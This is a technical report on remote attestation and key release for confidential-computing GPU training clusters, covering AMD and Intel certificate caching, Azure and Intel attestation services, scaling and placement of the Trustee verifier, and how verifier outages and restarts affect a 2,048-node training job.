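A key release based on an Azure Attestation token doesn't show that the node's GPUs are in confidential mode. Microsoft doesn't list GPUs among the hardware the service appraises, and its sample release policy requires only a genuine AMD processor and a compliant Azure confidential VM. A node whose GPU had failed attestation could still satisfy this policy and receive the key.

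The owner could have software inside the VM check the GPUs, through NRAS or a local verifier, before it requests the key. The release policy would have to require this software's measurements, which the sample policy doesn't. Azure would still release the key, but the launch would also use NVIDIA's services.

Intel's composite token might offer a simpler route. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, Key Vault may accept tokens from other attestation services if the tokens have the expected structure and the services support OpenID Connect. This standard lets Key Vault find the keys that verify a token's signature. Intel supports it and has separate attestation functions for compatibility with Azure Attestation. If those functions can include the GPU result in a form Key Vault can read, the release policy could require both the processor and the GPUs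 to pass.

An owner should test this with a real key release, because compatibility with Azure Attestation's tokens doesn't guarantee that they carry GPU results. Intel's limit would also slow the launch. Key Vault can release 2,000 short RSA keys in ten seconds, but only 1,000 nodes could obtain tokens every five minutes. For a cluster of this size, the convenience of a single token probably isn't worth the wait unless Intel agrees to raise the limit.

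## AMD and Intel processor certificates: live download or local cache

Intel Trust Authority and Azure Attestation manage the processor makers' certificates for their customers. Owners who run their own verifier have to manage the certificates themselves, and some verifiers download them from AMD or Intel during appraisal by default. A 16,384-GPU job can then fail to start because the certificate service is down or rejecting requests, even if the verifier has enough capacity. Most of these certificates stay valid for years, so owners can avoid the problem by downloading them before the launch.

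### A certificate for each AMD server

An AMD processor can sign its report on a confidential VM with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), this key is unique to one chip running one combination of firmware versions. The verifier needs the matching certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine AMD processor. An intermediate certificate for the product line links the VCEK certificate to AMD's root.

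AMD issues the certificates through its Key Distribution Service (KDS), which an IETF wiki page describes as one global internet service. A request contains the product name, the chip's hardware ID and its firmware versions. KDS generates a new VCEK certificate for every request and does not store them.

The whole fleet can share AMD's root and intermediate certificates, but not the VCEK certificates. *snp-verifier* (Liem and Kulke), a change to the open-source verifier Trustee, specifies one VCEK certificate per physical server. A first launch on 2,048 nodes therefore needs at least 2,048 downloads from KDS. A cache that starts empty doesn't reduce this number, because no two nodes need the same certificate.

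AMD doesn't give the capacity of KDS in its specification. If KDS issued ten certificates per second to one customer, the last node would get its certificate after about three and a half minutes. At one per second, the wait would be 34 minutes, which would waste about 9,300 GPU-hours.

Like Intel Trust Authority and Azure Key Vault, KDS may refuse requests with error 429. The response includes how long the client should wait. AMD gives no numerical limit but says the error typically occurs when identical requests arrive within ten seconds of each other. The first requests for 2,048 different chips shouldn't trigger this, but retries could. A client that retries after waits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds sends each retry within ten seconds of the previous request, so it should use the waiting time that KDS supplies instead.

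### How retries hid the original error

Trustee's developers encountered this throttling in their automated tests. Feldman-Fitzthum (2025) described it in the GitHub discussion of pull request 989, a proposal to add a cache. Trustee created a new verifier for each request and kept no certificates between requests, so it contacted KDS every time. When an attestation failed, either the client software or Kubernetes, the system managing the containers, retried automatically. Trustee then requested the same certificate again, and KDS refused the request.

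The tests therefore reported error 429 when the original failure was something else. Feldman-Fitzthum called these errors misleading. In a large launch, they could waste a lot of the operator's time. If all 2,048 nodes failed because the owner had entered a wrong measurement in the policy, the logs might fill with 429 errors, and the operator might start by investigating AMD's rate limits. Logging each node's first error separately from the retries would prevent this.

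KDS errors affect Secret Network as well as Trustee. Secret Network has its own tool for verifying confidential VMs and lists the errors in its troubleshooting guide. By default, a cache lets verification continue despite them, but users can choose a strict mode in which verification fails if KDS is unavailable.

### Keeping KDS out of the launch

The host can store its own certificate and supply it with the processor's report. AMD calls this combination an extended report. The verifier then doesn't have to download anything for that chip, and nobody has to maintain a central store of 2,048 files. A hostile host can't forge the certificate, and withholding it does no more harm than refusing to start the VM.

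An Azure confidential VM can similarly request its VCEK certificate and the rest of the chain from a metadata address available inside the VM, according to Microsoft's *Trusted Hardware Identity Management*. In October 2025, Trustee couldn't use host-supplied certificates. Feldman-Fitzthum explained that it had once supported them but lost that support when Linux kernel interfaces changed.

If the host doesn't supply the certificate, the verifier can cache it after the first download. This prevents the repeated requests that caused problems in Trustee's tests, and it lets a job restart on the same servers without contacting KDS. A first launch still needs all 2,048 downloads. The verifier should use the dates inside a certificate to decide how long to keep it. The sample KDS response on the IETF page carries a "no-cache" header, which requires clients to check with the server before reusing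 the file, although the certificate is valid for seven years.

A cluster can share one cache. Edgeless Systems built one for Contrast, its software for confidential containers, because AMD's and Intel's services occasionally became unavailable or limited requests. Its *Caching attestation collateral* explains that the cache stores a file for as long as the vendor specifies, or for one hour if the vendor doesn't specify. After that, the cache tries to fetch a new copy and returns the old one if this fails. Returning an old VCEK certificate is harmless, but the verifier should reject an expired revocation list.

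If a Contrast component can't reach the shared cache, it contacts AMD or Intel directly. This fallback is useful when one node has a network fault. But if the cache itself fails during a launch, thousands of components might request certificates from the vendors at once, causing the burst that the cache was meant to prevent.

The safest option is to install all the certificates before the launch. Liem and Kulke added a folder to Trustee for this purpose. The operator runs a command on each server to find the address of its certificate, downloads the certificate on any internet-connected machine and copies it into the folder. Slow downloads then matter little, because the GPUs can do other work in the meantime.

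Trustee uses KDS by default, so the operator has to change the configuration to use this folder. The operator can also list both sources, with the folder first and KDS as a fallback. If someone added a server to the cluster without updating the folder, that server could then still attest, provided KDS was available.

### Firmware updates and the cloud provider's certificate

A firmware update changes the VCEK, so the old certificate no longer matches the signature on the processor's report. If the operator updates 2,048 servers over a weekend and launches on Monday, the stored certificates will no longer work, even though they have years left before they expire. The verifier must then either download 2,048 new ones or reject every node.

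AMD lets customers request certificates for future firmware versions, so they can have the files before the update. They may only be able to do this so far ahead, because KDS rejects version numbers above the latest one for each component. Presumably AMD registers a new number before it releases the firmware. A test request would show whether the certificates are available yet.

The operator should also replace a chip's certificate when updating that server's firmware, because Trustee's folder has one file for each chip, whatever its firmware version. The old file is worth keeping in case the operator has to reverse the update.

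Cloud providers can avoid most of this work with a different key. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a key that is unique to a cloud provider and a firmware version instead of a chip. If all 2,048 servers belong to one provider and use the same processor line and firmware, they need one VLEK certificate instead of 2,048 VCEK certificates, or two during a gradual firmware update.

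The owner of the job can't download a VLEK certificate without the provider's help. Google's software library, documented on pkg.go.dev, can construct the certificate's address, but KDS also requires a secret that belongs to the provider. The provider therefore has to distribute the certificate, most simply by having each host send it with the report.

Because servers share a VLEK, someone who stole it could imitate any of the provider's servers with the same processor line and firmware version, whereas someone who stole a VCEK could imitate only one chip. The VLEK certificate also identifies the provider rather than the chip, so an owner can't use it to confirm that a report came from a particular server.

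### Intel's certificates and local cache

Intel's counterpart to the VCEK certificate is the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) certificate. It is specific to one server at one firmware level, and Intel issues it through its Provisioning Certification Service (PCS). A node needs this certificate to generate its evidence, so a missing certificate can make the launch fail before the verifier receives anything.

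The verifier needs other files from Intel, including revocation lists, the identity of the Intel software that signs the evidence, and the TCB Info file, which lists firmware levels and their security status. All servers of the same platform type can share one TCB Info file.

Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* requires production systems to use a cache rather than download certificates live for each attestation, with an exception for low-frequency uses such as testing. PCS limits the rate of all requests, and customers without an API key share one allowance. A launch without a key could fail because other customers had used up the allowance. Intel gives customers with a key a separate quota, but doesn't publish its size in the interface documentation. PCS, like KDS, sends clients over the limit error 429 and a waiting time.

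The operator must also register each multi-processor server with Intel, or supply equivalent data with the certificate request. If the registration is missing or is out of date after a security update, PCS returns error 404. Retries can't fix this, so client software should treat it differently from error 429.

Intel provides a cache, the Provisioning Certificate Caching Service (PCCS), which the operator runs on site. Intel's *Cache Fill Modes* describes three modes, and the choice of mode determines whether a launch depends on Intel's servers.

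| PCCS mode | When it contacts Intel | First launch of 2,048 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| LAZY | Whenever it lacks a valid copy | Up to 2,048 requests for PCK certificates |
| REQ | When the operator registers servers or refreshes the cache | None, if every server is registered |
| OFFLINE | Never | None, if the operator has loaded every file |

LAZY mode needs the least work, but installing it just before the first launch gains almost nothing, because the cache is still empty and has to pass every node's request on to Intel. If Intel's service is unavailable, the cache returns a 404 error, according to Intel's *API Specification for PCCS*. Operators can fill the cache before launch by running a rehearsal on all the servers or by using REQ mode, which fetches each server's certificate during setup.

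In REQ mode, the cache doesn't contact Intel while the cluster is running, even if a file has expired. The TCB Info file in Intel's example is due for replacement 30 days after its issue. If nobody refreshes it, every node could fail when a job restarts on day 31, so the operator should schedule the refresh well before then.

A security flaw can force an earlier update. Intel then publishes new PCK certificates for the affected servers and new verification files for all servers, according to Intel's *Cache Management Flows*. Operators can choose when the verifier applies the new rules, which is usually either the day Intel discloses the flaw (the "early" option) or 12 months later (the "standard" option, which is the default).

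A self-run verifier can use either the standard or the early option, whereas Intel Trust Authority always uses the latest data. With the standard option, a newly announced flaw is unlikely to stop a launch immediately, but a server with that flaw may pass verification for a year. An owner whose weights are especially valuable could use the early option and install updates before launching.

The table lists the main files and when they need replacing.

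| File | Shared by | Normal lifetime | Reason for earlier replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD VCEK certificate | One server | 7 years | Firmware update |
| AMD VLEK certificate | Provider's servers with the same product and firmware | 7 years | Firmware update |
| AMD root and intermediate certificates | One product line | 25 years | Revocation |
| AMD revocation list | One product line | Until the date in the file | New revocation |
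| Intel PCK certificate | One server | 7 years in Intel's example | Firmware update |
| Intel TCB Info | One platform type | 30 days in Intel's example | Newly disclosed flaw |

The files specific to each server last for years, and the files that expire quickly are shared by many servers. An operator can therefore download the many server-specific files once and then refresh only the few shared ones until the next firmware update.

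### Azure's hardware identity cache

On Azure, Microsoft runs the cache through its Trusted Hardware Identity Management service, which stores AMD's and Intel's files for confidential machines. Azure Attestation uses the same data. Microsoft recommends the service because it offers high availability and reduces dependence on services outside Azure.

On Azure servers with fourth-generation or later Xeon Scalable processors, a virtual machine can get its PCK certificate only from Microsoft's cache. Microsoft registers these servers in a way that leaves Intel without the keys it needs to issue further certificates on request. Anyone requesting a certificate also has to supply server data that Azure doesn't give to virtual machines. A verifier can still download the other files from Intel.

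A node can store the PCK certificate and verification files it receives, and Microsoft's sample configuration keeps both for 24 hours. This would help if the same VM restarts the next morning, but a new VM has nothing stored and has to contact Microsoft's cache.

Microsoft supplies older TCB Info by default to give customers time to update their software, because attestation against Intel's newest data would fail for those who hadn't. Azure Attestation accepts the older data because it ignores the date by which Intel expects a file to be replaced. A self-run verifier that enforces this date would reject the older data.

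In *Azure THIM has expired*, Curtis (2025) reported a failure of this kind in May 2025. Curtis's services couldn't start because Azure's cache was supplying Intel data from 2023, and the verification software reported an expired certificate. This is one customer's account, so it doesn't show how widespread the problem was. The services used Intel's older SGX technology, but a training cluster could fail in the same way. Before a launch, the operator should check the dates on the files from Azure's cache and, if necessary, configure the verifier to get everything except the PCK certificate from Intel.

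### Verifying an AMD server without an internet connection

On an isolated site, somebody has to carry the files in. Anjuna documents the whole procedure for its Policy Manager, which verifies a server and then supplies the server's secrets. Anjuna's *Provisioning attestation certificates for offline verification* gives the steps for the host.

1. On each isolated server, the operator generates a descriptor, a small file that identifies the certificates the server needs.
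2. On a connected machine, the operator uses the descriptor to download the VCEK certificate and AMD's root and intermediate certificates.
3. The operator copies these files to the server and installs them. Anjuna's tool first checks the chain against AMD's root key.
4. On the connected machine, the operator downloads AMD's revocation list for the processor's product line. The operator loads it into the Policy Manager and sets the source of revocation data to "local".
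5. When the confidential container starts, Anjuna's software reads the certificates from the host and sends them with the processor's report.
6. The Policy Manager checks the report, the certificate chain and the revocation list without contacting AMD.

The first three steps produce a descriptor and a VCEK certificate for each server, so an operator with 2,048 servers would want to automate them. The operator has to repeat these steps after every firmware update. Step 4 needs only one file if all the processors belong to the same product line.

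If a server at a site with internet access never received its certificates, Anjuna's software logs a warning and the Policy Manager downloads them from AMD's KDS. Attestation still succeeds, so the missing certificates are easy to overlook. An operator who wants the launch not to depend on AMD should search the logs for this warning during a rehearsal.

The revocation list needs updating most often. According to Anjuna, the Policy Manager accepts a new list only if AMD's root key signed it, it is no older than the stored list and it hasn't expired. By default, the Policy Manager treats the list as stale after 24 hours, well before AMD's expiry date. The operator can load a new copy every day, or turn off the 24-hour limit and rely on AMD's expiry date, but will then notice revocations later. A site that already receives NVIDIA's OCSP responses every day can add AMD's list to the same delivery.

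Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration* describes an emergency setting that suspends revocation checks for a limited period. This could allow a launch to proceed when a late delivery leaves the site without a current revocation list. The owner of the weights should control the setting, because a hostile site operator could delay the delivery on purpose.

AMD's revocation list probably can't block a single stolen VCEK, because such lists identify certificates by issuer and serial number, and AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. The list seems better suited to revoking the intermediate certificate, which would make every server in the product line fail verification. An owner who learned that one chip's key had leaked would have to block that chip's hardware ID in the verifier's own policy.

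## Trustee: a verifier and key server that the job's owner runs

Owners who don't want to be subject to Intel's rate limit or Azure's key-release rules can run Trustee, the open-source verifier of the Confidential Containers project. It checks a node's evidence and releases the job's keys, so it can replace both a hosted verifier and a hosted key service. The owner decides how many servers to run it on. By default, though, Trustee sends GPU evidence to NRAS, so an NRAS outage can still stop a launch.

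### Three services and two policies

According to Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee*, Trustee has three services. The Key Broker Service (KBS) receives every request from the nodes and releases the secrets. It passes evidence to the Attestation Service, which appraises it. The Reference Value Provider Service stores the measurements that the Attestation Service expects. Red Hat explains that, in RFC 9334's terms, the KBS is the relying party and the Attestation Service is the verifier.

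The owner controls two policies. The attestation policy determines how the Attestation Service compares each device's measurements with the reference values and what rating the device gets. The resource policy determines which secrets the KBS releases to a machine with those ratings.

The default resource policy isn't safe for a training job because it releases any secret to any machine with genuine confidential hardware, whatever software the machine runs. The stricter example policies from Confidential Containers require a passing rating for "cpu0", the processor, but don't check any GPUs, so a node whose GPU failed attestation could still receive the key to the weights. The owner has to add a rule requiring all eight GPUs to pass.

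### Three round trips for the first key

The *KBS Attestation Protocol* sets out the exchange between a node and the KBS:

1. The node asks to authenticate. The KBS returns a nonce and a cookie that identifies the session.
2. The node creates a temporary key pair inside its confidential VM and sends the public key with its evidence. If the evidence passes, the KBS returns an attestation token.
3. The node requests a secret and presents either the cookie or the token. The KBS applies the resource policy, encrypts the secret so that only the node's private key can unlock it, and returns it.

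The evidence in step 2 covers the processor and the GPUs together. The node collects the GPU reports first and puts a digest of them in the report that the processor signs, so nobody can remove or swap a GPU's report on the way.

A node therefore needs three round trips to get its first secret, and a launch on 2,048 nodes creates 6,144 requests. Only the 2,048 requests in step 2 involve an appraisal. Each further secret takes one more round trip, because the node can reuse its cookie or token. Nodes may need several secrets, since NVIDIA's *Attestation* lists encrypted container images and private image registries among the features that depend on secrets from Trustee. If each node fetches an image key, a registry password and the training key, it makes five requests, and the total rises to 10,240.

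By default, the token contains the raw evidence. The node sends the token in an HTTP header, and servers limit header size. NVIDIA warns in another edition of *Attestation* that VMs with many GPUs can exceed this limit, so a test on a one-GPU machine might pass while every eight-GPU node fails. Setting `verbose_token` to false in the Attestation Service's configuration fixes this by shortening the token.

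### What has to scale

None of the main publishers of Trustee documentation says how many nodes Trustee can handle. NVIDIA tells integrators to measure how long attestation and key release take, but gives no results. The job's owner can still estimate which parts of the work might become a bottleneck.

Trustee can probably handle the signature checks. If it appraises the GPUs itself and checks the five-certificate chain that Gu and colleagues traced, it verifies four certificates and one report per GPU, or 40 signatures for a node's eight GPUs. An AMD processor adds three, for a total of 43 per node and 88,064 for the cluster. Assuming each check takes one millisecond, the cluster's checks would take 88 seconds on one processor core or about seven seconds on 12.

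Trustee's policy engine evaluates the attestation policy once per device. A Blackwell node has nine devices that sign evidence, so the launch causes 18,432 evaluations. The resource policy adds at least 2,048 more. These policies are small programs that compare a few values, but an owner who writes a long one should time it.

The load on the key store depends on which store the owner chooses. By default, Trustee keeps secrets in local files, which are fast to read. It can also fetch them from HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secret store, as NVFlare's *HashiCorp Vault and Trustee KBS Joint Deployment Guide* describes. Vault may then have to answer at least 2,048 requests during the launch. Trustee logs in to Vault with a token from its configuration file, and if that token has expired, no node can get a key.

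Confidential Containers describes a setup that copies secrets from Azure Key Vault into Trustee's file system when Trustee starts. The nodes' requests then shouldn't count against Key Vault's transaction limits.

A wrong policy could multiply all this work. In NVIDIA's sample run, the client restarts the whole exchange after a policy denial. If 2,048 nodes did this, Trustee would repeat appraisals that couldn't lead to a key.

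### Running several copies

One copy of Trustee is a single point of failure, so an owner will want at least two. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* shows how to set the number of replicas, using three as an example, but doesn't explain whether the replicas share sessions or token-signing keys. NVIDIA's release doesn't cover high availability, which NVIDIA leaves to the operator. Red Hat has a ticket titled *document support for Trustee high-availability and persistency*, marked "documentation only needed". This suggests that Red Hat thinks the software already supports both, but an owner should test them before relying on them.

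Sharing matters because the three steps depend on one another. The replica that receives the evidence needs the nonce that the node received in step 1. The replica that releases the secret has to be able to validate the cookie or the token's signature. In Red Hat's sample log, Trustee finds no signing key in its configuration and creates a temporary one. If every replica did this, each would reject the others' tokens.

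If the replicas share nothing and a load balancer sends each request to one of three replicas at random, the second and third requests each have a one-in-three chance of reaching the replica that handled the first. Only one node in nine, or about 228 of 2,048, gets its key on the first attempt.

The retries would also cancel out the extra capacity. Each completed appraisal has a one-in-three chance of leading to a key, so a node needs three appraisals on average, and three replicas would finish no sooner than one.

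If all the replicas share a signing key, each can accept tokens issued by the others, which removes this waste. Nodes should present the token rather than the cookie in step 3. Steps 1 and 2 still have to reach the same replica unless the replicas also share their sessions.

*Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), by kvant, a company that runs confidential containers, recommends that traffic stay encrypted until it reaches Trustee. If it does, the load balancer can't read cookies, which load balancers often use to keep a client on one server. It can assign nodes to replicas by network address instead, though nodes that share an address would all go to the same replica. It would also help if each node kept one connection open for the whole exchange.

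When a replica fails, its unfinished sessions are probably lost, and the nodes in them have to start again. Nodes that already hold a token can go to another replica if it has the same signing key. A sample configuration in Red Hat's *3.4. kbs-config config map の作成* makes tokens valid for only five minutes, so with that setting the nodes have to switch quickly. An owner can test this by stopping one replica during a rehearsal.

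The token may also let the owner divide the work between two groups of servers, one that handles attestation and one that stores and releases the training key. According to the *KBS Attestation Protocol*, a node can use its token to request resources from other services as well as from the KBS that issued it. The owner could then add attestation servers without storing the training key on them. The attestation servers would still need strong protection, because anyone who steals their signing key can issue a passing token and use it to request the training key.

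### Checking GPUs with or without NVIDIA

Trustee can check a GPU in two ways. In remote mode, it forwards the evidence to NRAS and applies the owner's policy to the result. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover*, the nodes then don't need internet access, because only Trustee contacts NVIDIA.

All the NRAS traffic for the cluster then comes from a few Trustee servers. Trustee splits a node's evidence into separate pieces for each device, so it may call NRAS once per GPU, which would mean 16,384 calls instead of 2,048. Red Hat describes two remote-mode settings, the mode and an optional web address, but no field for an NVIDIA API key. If Trustee sends these calls without a key, NVIDIA may throttle them, and adding replicas won't help. The owner should check how the installed version makes these calls before planning a large launch around it.

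In local mode, Trustee compares the GPU's measurements with values that the owner has stored. Red Hat says this mode needs no connection to NVIDIA, unlike NVIDIA's own local verifier. But the owner has to obtain the correct measurements for every driver and firmware version, and Trustee can't check whether NVIDIA has revoked a GPU's certificate. The owner should therefore follow NVIDIA's security notices and block revoked devices by hand.

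The processor's certificates are a separate dependency. If Trustee downloads them live, AMD's throttling can delay the launch.

| GPU check | Processor certificates | Outside services needed at launch | Who maintains the GPU's expected measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRAS | Live download | NVIDIA and the processor maker | NVIDIA |
| NRAS | Stored copies | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Local mode | Live download | Processor maker | Owner |
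| Local mode | Stored copies | None | Owner |

Customers who want commercial support can use Red Hat's build of Trustee, which runs on OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. With OpenShift sandboxed containers 1.13 and Trustee 1.2, Red Hat moved NRAS-based GPU attestation from preview to full production support. For multi-GPU work, it announced support for NVIDIA's DGX B200 on a single Intel node. It did not mention jobs that span thousands of nodes, so the owner of such a job should ask what the support contract covers.

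Red Hat's support for isolated sites is further along for CPUs than for GPUs. Trustee could already attest AMD machines without an outside connection, and version 1.2 adds Intel TDX. Red Hat's planning ticket, *Implement NVIDIA NRAS based Trustee for CoCo with GPU on Bare Metal*, called for documentation of both connected and air-gapped setups. But an air-gapped cluster can't reach NRAS, and Red Hat didn't support local mode in version 1.12. The announcement of 1.13 mentions only NRAS for GPUs. A customer with an isolated GPU cluster should therefore confirm with Red Hat before buying that Trustee can attest the GPUs without an outside connection.

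The AMD procedure also takes work at this scale. In the edition of Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* for disconnected sites, the administrator stores each server's certificate as a separate Kubernetes secret and adds an entry for it to Trustee's configuration, so a cluster of 2,048 servers needs 2,048 of each. Red Hat's script runs on each server and downloads that server's certificate from AMD, so the administrator has to run it while the servers can still reach AMD. Adding a replacement server later requires a configuration change, which restarts Trustee, so it's best not to do this during a launch.

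### What the owner takes on

Running Trustee removes Intel's rate limit. The owner can add servers, rehearse at full load and decide which software may receive the keys. A hosted service gives the owner much less control. But with Trustee, the owner's staff become responsible for mistakes that could stop every node at once.

Reference values are likely to take the most time. kvant says that in most deployments they take more effort than writing policies. In Red Hat's build, the list starts empty, and the owner uses a tool to calculate the values for a particular software release. New values can take several minutes to reach Trustee, so a job launched right after an update might fail because they haven't arrived yet.

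Red Hat's example creates a web certificate for Trustee that expires after 365 days. As kvant explains, each VM's measured startup settings can include this certificate, so that nobody can quietly redirect the VM to another server. If they do, replacing the certificate changes the VM's measurements, and Trustee will reject every node until the owner updates the reference values. Putting a long-lived issuing certificate in the startup settings instead should avoid this.

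The owner should control Trustee's own software the same way, by specifying the exact version of each component. NVIDIA warns that the installation files for version 0.21.0 download whatever version is newest at the time, so two replicas installed a week apart could run different code and return different results.

Whether Trustee is worth running depends mostly on how often the job starts. An owner who launches once or twice a year may prefer Intel's ten-minute wait to maintaining another critical service. Trustee looks like the better choice for a cluster that restarts every day, or for an owner who needs to launch when outside services are down. But in remote mode it removes only part of the dependence on vendors.

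### Where Trustee can safely run

Trustee doesn't need a GPU or confidential hardware, so the simplest place to run it is an ordinary server that the job's owner controls. It shouldn't run on an ordinary server that the cluster's operator controls, because the operator could read the training key from Trustee's memory or change the policy to release the key to any machine. Red Hat therefore tells customers to install Trustee on a separate, trusted cluster.

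kvant illustrates the problem with an administrator who wants to read data inside a confidential VM. The administrator first tries to open a command line in the VM, but the VM's own policy forbids it. Editing that policy changes the VM's measurements, so Trustee withholds the secrets. If the administrator also controlled Trustee, this defence would fail, because adding the altered measurements to the list of accepted values would be enough to get the secrets released.

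An owner without a suitable server can run Trustee in its own confidential VM, even in the operator's data centre. Confidential Containers lists a protected environment like this as an option, though official support for running Trustee inside Confidential Containers is still in development. The owner has to attest this VM before trusting it with anything, which could work like this:

1. The owner builds a VM image that contains Trustee and calculates its expected measurements.
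2. The operator starts the image as a confidential VM, and software inside it creates a key pair.
3. The owner sends a nonce. The processor signs a report that covers the nonce, the VM's measurements and the public key.
4. The owner checks the report on a trusted computer, such as a laptop.
5. The owner encrypts the training key, the policies and the reference values with that public key and sends them to the VM.

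The owner verifies two or three Trustee VMs directly, and those verify the other 2,048, so the laptop never has to handle the launch burst.

A restart is less convenient, because a new VM has none of the secrets and the owner has to repeat steps 3 to 5. If this happens at night, someone has to be available, or a small service that the owner controls has to do it automatically. Storing the secrets on an encrypted disk would avoid the wait, but sending the current policy at every start is safer, because the operator could restore an old copy of the disk with an outdated policy.

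kvant runs Trustee on IBM LinuxONE, which has its own form of confidential computing. One advantage of using different hardware is that a flaw in AMD's or Intel's protection wouldn't expose the verifier along with the nodes. kvant calls the resulting chain of trust close to unbreakable, which seems too strong. The hardware can't correct a careless policy, and kvant's customers still need to attest its Trustee or take kvant's word for how it runs.

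The operator can also switch off a confidential VM that runs Trustee. This wouldn't reveal the keys, but no new node could start until the owner had another copy running. An owner who puts Trustee in the operator's data centre should keep at least one replica somewhere else.

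## What a verifier outage does to a training run

An outage of the verifier or the key broker stops a training job only if a node needs a new attestation before the service comes back. A job that is running normally doesn't need one, so it can continue during the outage. But faults interrupt a large job several times a day, and many of them force at least one node to restart with nothing in memory. If that node can't attest, the other 2,047 nodes wait until it can.

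### Which restarts need a new attestation

At first launch, every confidential VM is new and holds no keys, so every node has to attest. Nodes can't reuse evidence from an earlier launch, because the verifier in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* rejects stale evidence.

Restarting the training program on a live VM is much easier because the VM's memory is intact. If the VM still holds the decryption key, the program can load the last checkpoint without contacting any other service. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system in which the key broker releases a disk key once per boot and the VM uses it to unlock its whole disk, so any later process can read the disk. A training program that fetches a key and keeps it only in its own memory loses the key in a crash and needs the broker again.

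The GPU driver also has to stay loaded. It normally shuts down when the last program using the GPU exits. NVIDIA warns that in confidential mode this shutdown destroys the keys the driver shares with the GPU, and that the GPU won't open a new session until a reset has wiped it. A background program called the persistence daemon keeps the driver loaded. Without it, a crashed training program can lead to a GPU reset. Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs* warns that restarting the daemon can also break the secure connection and force a reboot of the VM.

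Restarting a training job on Kubernetes can also require as much attestation as launching it. In NVIDIA's container design, each pod (the unit that Kubernetes starts and stops) runs in its own confidential VM. If an operator restarts training by deleting and recreating the pods, all 2,048 new VMs have to attest.

A reboot erases the VM's memory, including the key, so the node has to attest again. After a GPU reset, the VM may still be running with the key in memory, but the old GPU report no longer shows the GPU's current state, because the host may have changed the GPU's firmware or mode during the reset. Software in the VM should appraise the GPU again before sending it any weights. A local verifier with stored collateral can do this without the key broker.

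| Event | What the node still has | New attestation needed |
|---|---|---|
| First launch | Nothing | Yes, on every node |
| Program restarts, VM and driver stay up | Key and GPU session | No |
| GPU reset, VM stays up | Key, but no GPU session | Yes, for the GPU |
| Reboot or replacement machine | Nothing | Yes |
| Uninterrupted running | Everything | No, unless the owner requires periodic checks |

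Ordinary encrypted storage behaves similarly. According to StorMagic's *SvKMS Failure Scenarios and Expected Outcomes*, when every key server is offline, running systems keep working because the key is in memory, but a system that reboots stays locked.

Periodic checks reduce this protection. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware*, running machines attest again at regular intervals, which can reveal a problem mid-run. But suppose each node attests once an hour, at times spread evenly over the hour, and the scheduler removes any node that misses a check. During a 15-minute outage, the scheduler would remove about 512 of 2,048 nodes, and a synchronous job would stop at the first removal. The scheduler should remove a node immediately if the verifier rejects its evidence, but allow more time if the verifier doesn't answer.

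A job can also create this dependence by accident, for example by fetching a new key from the broker for every checkpoint. It is safer to fetch one key at the start and use it to encrypt the checkpoint keys.

### When a node can reuse a token or a key

A program that has lost its key can use an unexpired attestation token to request it again if the key broker is up. This is safe if, since the verifier issued the token, the same VM has run continuously, nobody has reset its GPUs, and the owner hasn't learned of a revocation or tightened the policy.

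The broker can enforce the first condition cryptographically by encrypting the key so that only a private key inside that VM can unlock it, as Trustee and Azure Key Vault do. A reboot erases the private key and makes the old token useless, so the software shouldn't save the private key to disk, where it would survive.

Phala runs a cloud of confidential VMs, and its software likewise ties attestation to a private key inside the VM instead of repeating it for each connection. Phala's *dstack security update attestation pipeline hardening* calls this a design tradeoff, because an attacker could exploit it only by extracting the private key from a running VM. The same reasoning applies to a training node, because an attacker who can read the VM's memory can already read the weights, and a fresh attestation wouldn't protect the weights.

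A token helps only until it expires. Azure's eight-hour token may outlast a five-hour outage, but the five-minute token in Red Hat's sample won't. A key in memory has no time limit and works even if the broker is down, but the owner can't withdraw it. If the owner disables the key at the broker, a node that restarts only its training program will keep using it. The extra risk is small for the weights, which are in memory anyway, but a key might also open older models or data that the run doesn't use. The owner should give each job a key that opens only what it needs.

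Phala also documents a mode in which each VM generates its own keys and seals them to its hardware, with no separate key service. It recommends this mode for development, testing and single machines. The keys can't move to another VM, so the mode wouldn't help when a new node has to replace a failed one.

### Phala's attestation failure

For 201 minutes from 23:43 UTC on 29 August 2025, the confidential VMs on one of Phala's production hosts couldn't obtain attestations, according to Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025). No new VM could launch on that host. Phala's *KMS and key delivery* explains that VMs in its usual production mode send an attestation to the key service when they start. A VM without one can't get its keys. Existing VMs couldn't obtain new attestations either, but Phala doesn't report that their programs stopped.

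Phala traced the logged error "No certificate data for this platform" to the Quote Generation Service, the Intel software on the host that produces the processor's signed reports. The service had failed after a network problem and sent malformed requests to the local certificate cache, which answered with error 404. The logged error looks like a lost certificate cache, and Intel tells operators it means the server isn't registered correctly, but restarting the service fixed the problem.

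Phala learned of the failure only when a customer reported it, 71 minutes after it began. Engineers needed another 109 minutes to identify the failed service, and attestation was working again 17 minutes after that. Running a test attestation on each host every few minutes would have removed most of the 71-minute delay.

The verifier didn't cause this failure, and a second one would have had no evidence to check. For a training job, the best response to such a failure is to replace the host. Holding a 2,048-node launch for this one host would have wasted about 55,000 GPU-hours.

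### Azure's managed-identity outage

Azure's February 2026 outage affected its identity service, not its attestation service. A node on Azure needs tokens from both before Key Vault releases its key, so an identity outage can block the key. The outage also showed how a backlog can overwhelm a service of this kind.

Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that at 18:03 UTC on 2 February, an automated job began to block anonymous access to storage accounts that needed it. These accounts held packages that Azure uses to set up virtual machines, so customers in several regions couldn't reliably create or scale them. Microsoft gradually restored access that evening, and the waiting operations all resumed at once.

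At 00:08 the surge overwhelmed the managed-identity service in the East US region. Automatic retries added to the load, and Azure's routing sent some of them to West US, where the service failed too. Microsoft added servers, then a larger set by 02:00, but the retries still exceeded capacity. At 03:55 Microsoft began removing all traffic so the servers could recover. It gradually let traffic back in from 04:25, and the backlog was clear by 06:05.

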